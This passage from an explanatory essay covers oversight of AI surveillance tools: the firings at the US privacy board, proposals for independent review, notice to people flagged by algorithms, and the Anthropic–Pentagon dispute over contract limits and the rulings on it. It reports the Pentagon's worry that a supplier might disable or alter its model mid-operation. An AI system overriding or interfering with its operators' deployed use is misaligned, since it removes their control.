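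Two of those members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won reinstatement in May 2025, but in July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the order. It then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). Their case was still unresolved in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the members. If the president can remove members at will, the board will find it harder to criticise his agencies even when it has a quorum.

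### Proposals and the objection from secrecy

Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, proposes extending the Privacy Act to cover more data and adding independent oversight. In Britain, a commentary in about:intel on RUSI's study for GCHQ recommends that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office review AI continuously as agencies develop and deploy it, and hear from civil society as well as the security community. Horsley wants the New Zealand agencies to build independent oversight into their procedures while they are still starting to adopt AI.

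Agencies object that openness would expose their methods, and Horsley largely accepts this. New Zealand's intelligence agencies have not signed the government's Algorithm Charter, which commits public bodies to transparency and to providing a way to challenge decisions informed by algorithms. Horsley agrees that the charter's wording suits agencies that do not work covertly, and he found the intelligence agencies' policies reasonably consistent with its principles. The agencies do not always agree with him. When he questioned whether a warrant covering a group of possible terrorists was lawful, the domestic security service replied that it would have been "irresponsible" not to use all its powers, the NZ Herald reports.

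As with the Border Patrol's plate readers, the need for secrecy can justify hiding the patterns a tool looks for, but it does not justify hiding how many people the tool flags or how often it is wrong. Secrecy is also a poor reason to keep the patterns from an inspector with security clearance.

Notifying people is harder, because writing to all 50,450 people flagged in the invented search of travellers would alert the real couriers and alarm 50,000 others, most of whom a reviewer would clear within minutes. German police must usually tell people about covert measures such as phone tapping once doing so no longer endangers the investigation. A similar rule could cover anyone officers stopped, questioned or watched for a long time because of a flag. The nurse would then learn, perhaps six months late, why police had searched her, and could ask them to correct the pattern before the next stop.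 An inspector would have to check a sample of the cases where the agency claimed notice was still too dangerous.

### May a supplier restrict how an agency uses its model?

Besides warning an agency about a tool's weaknesses, a supplier can refuse to sell it for some purposes. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, which used Anthropic's model Claude in Maven and elsewhere. Anthropic had dropped many of its usual restrictions for military customers but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

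In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic refused to give up the last two restrictions. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he barred military contractors from doing business with it.

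The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had raised no such concerns and that no vendor would have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed that officials call it when they needed an exception, which he said would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation. He also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war.

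Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation and that it accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But it considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not first given it a fair chance to respond. The court also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

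On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority left it to the defence secretary to weigh the risks of new technology.

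On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

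Neither court held that a supplier can force the government to accept its limits, or that a supplier may not ask for them. The courts disagreed about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses the government's terms. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a company will take a much greater risk by refusing, and may be less willing to admit that its product is unsuitable for a task.

Anthropic's two restrictions would also not have covered most targeting. An officer approves each strike in Maven, so a ban on autonomous warfare would not obviously apply, and a ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not protect anyone else. The restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

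A supplier is in a good position to say what its model cannot do reliably, because it has seen the model fail in testing. An agency that overrides that warning should have to record why, so that it cannot later blame the supplier or the officer who used the tool. The legislature should decide whether police or soldiers may use a model for something it does well, partly because a company's refusal may only send the work to a competitor.
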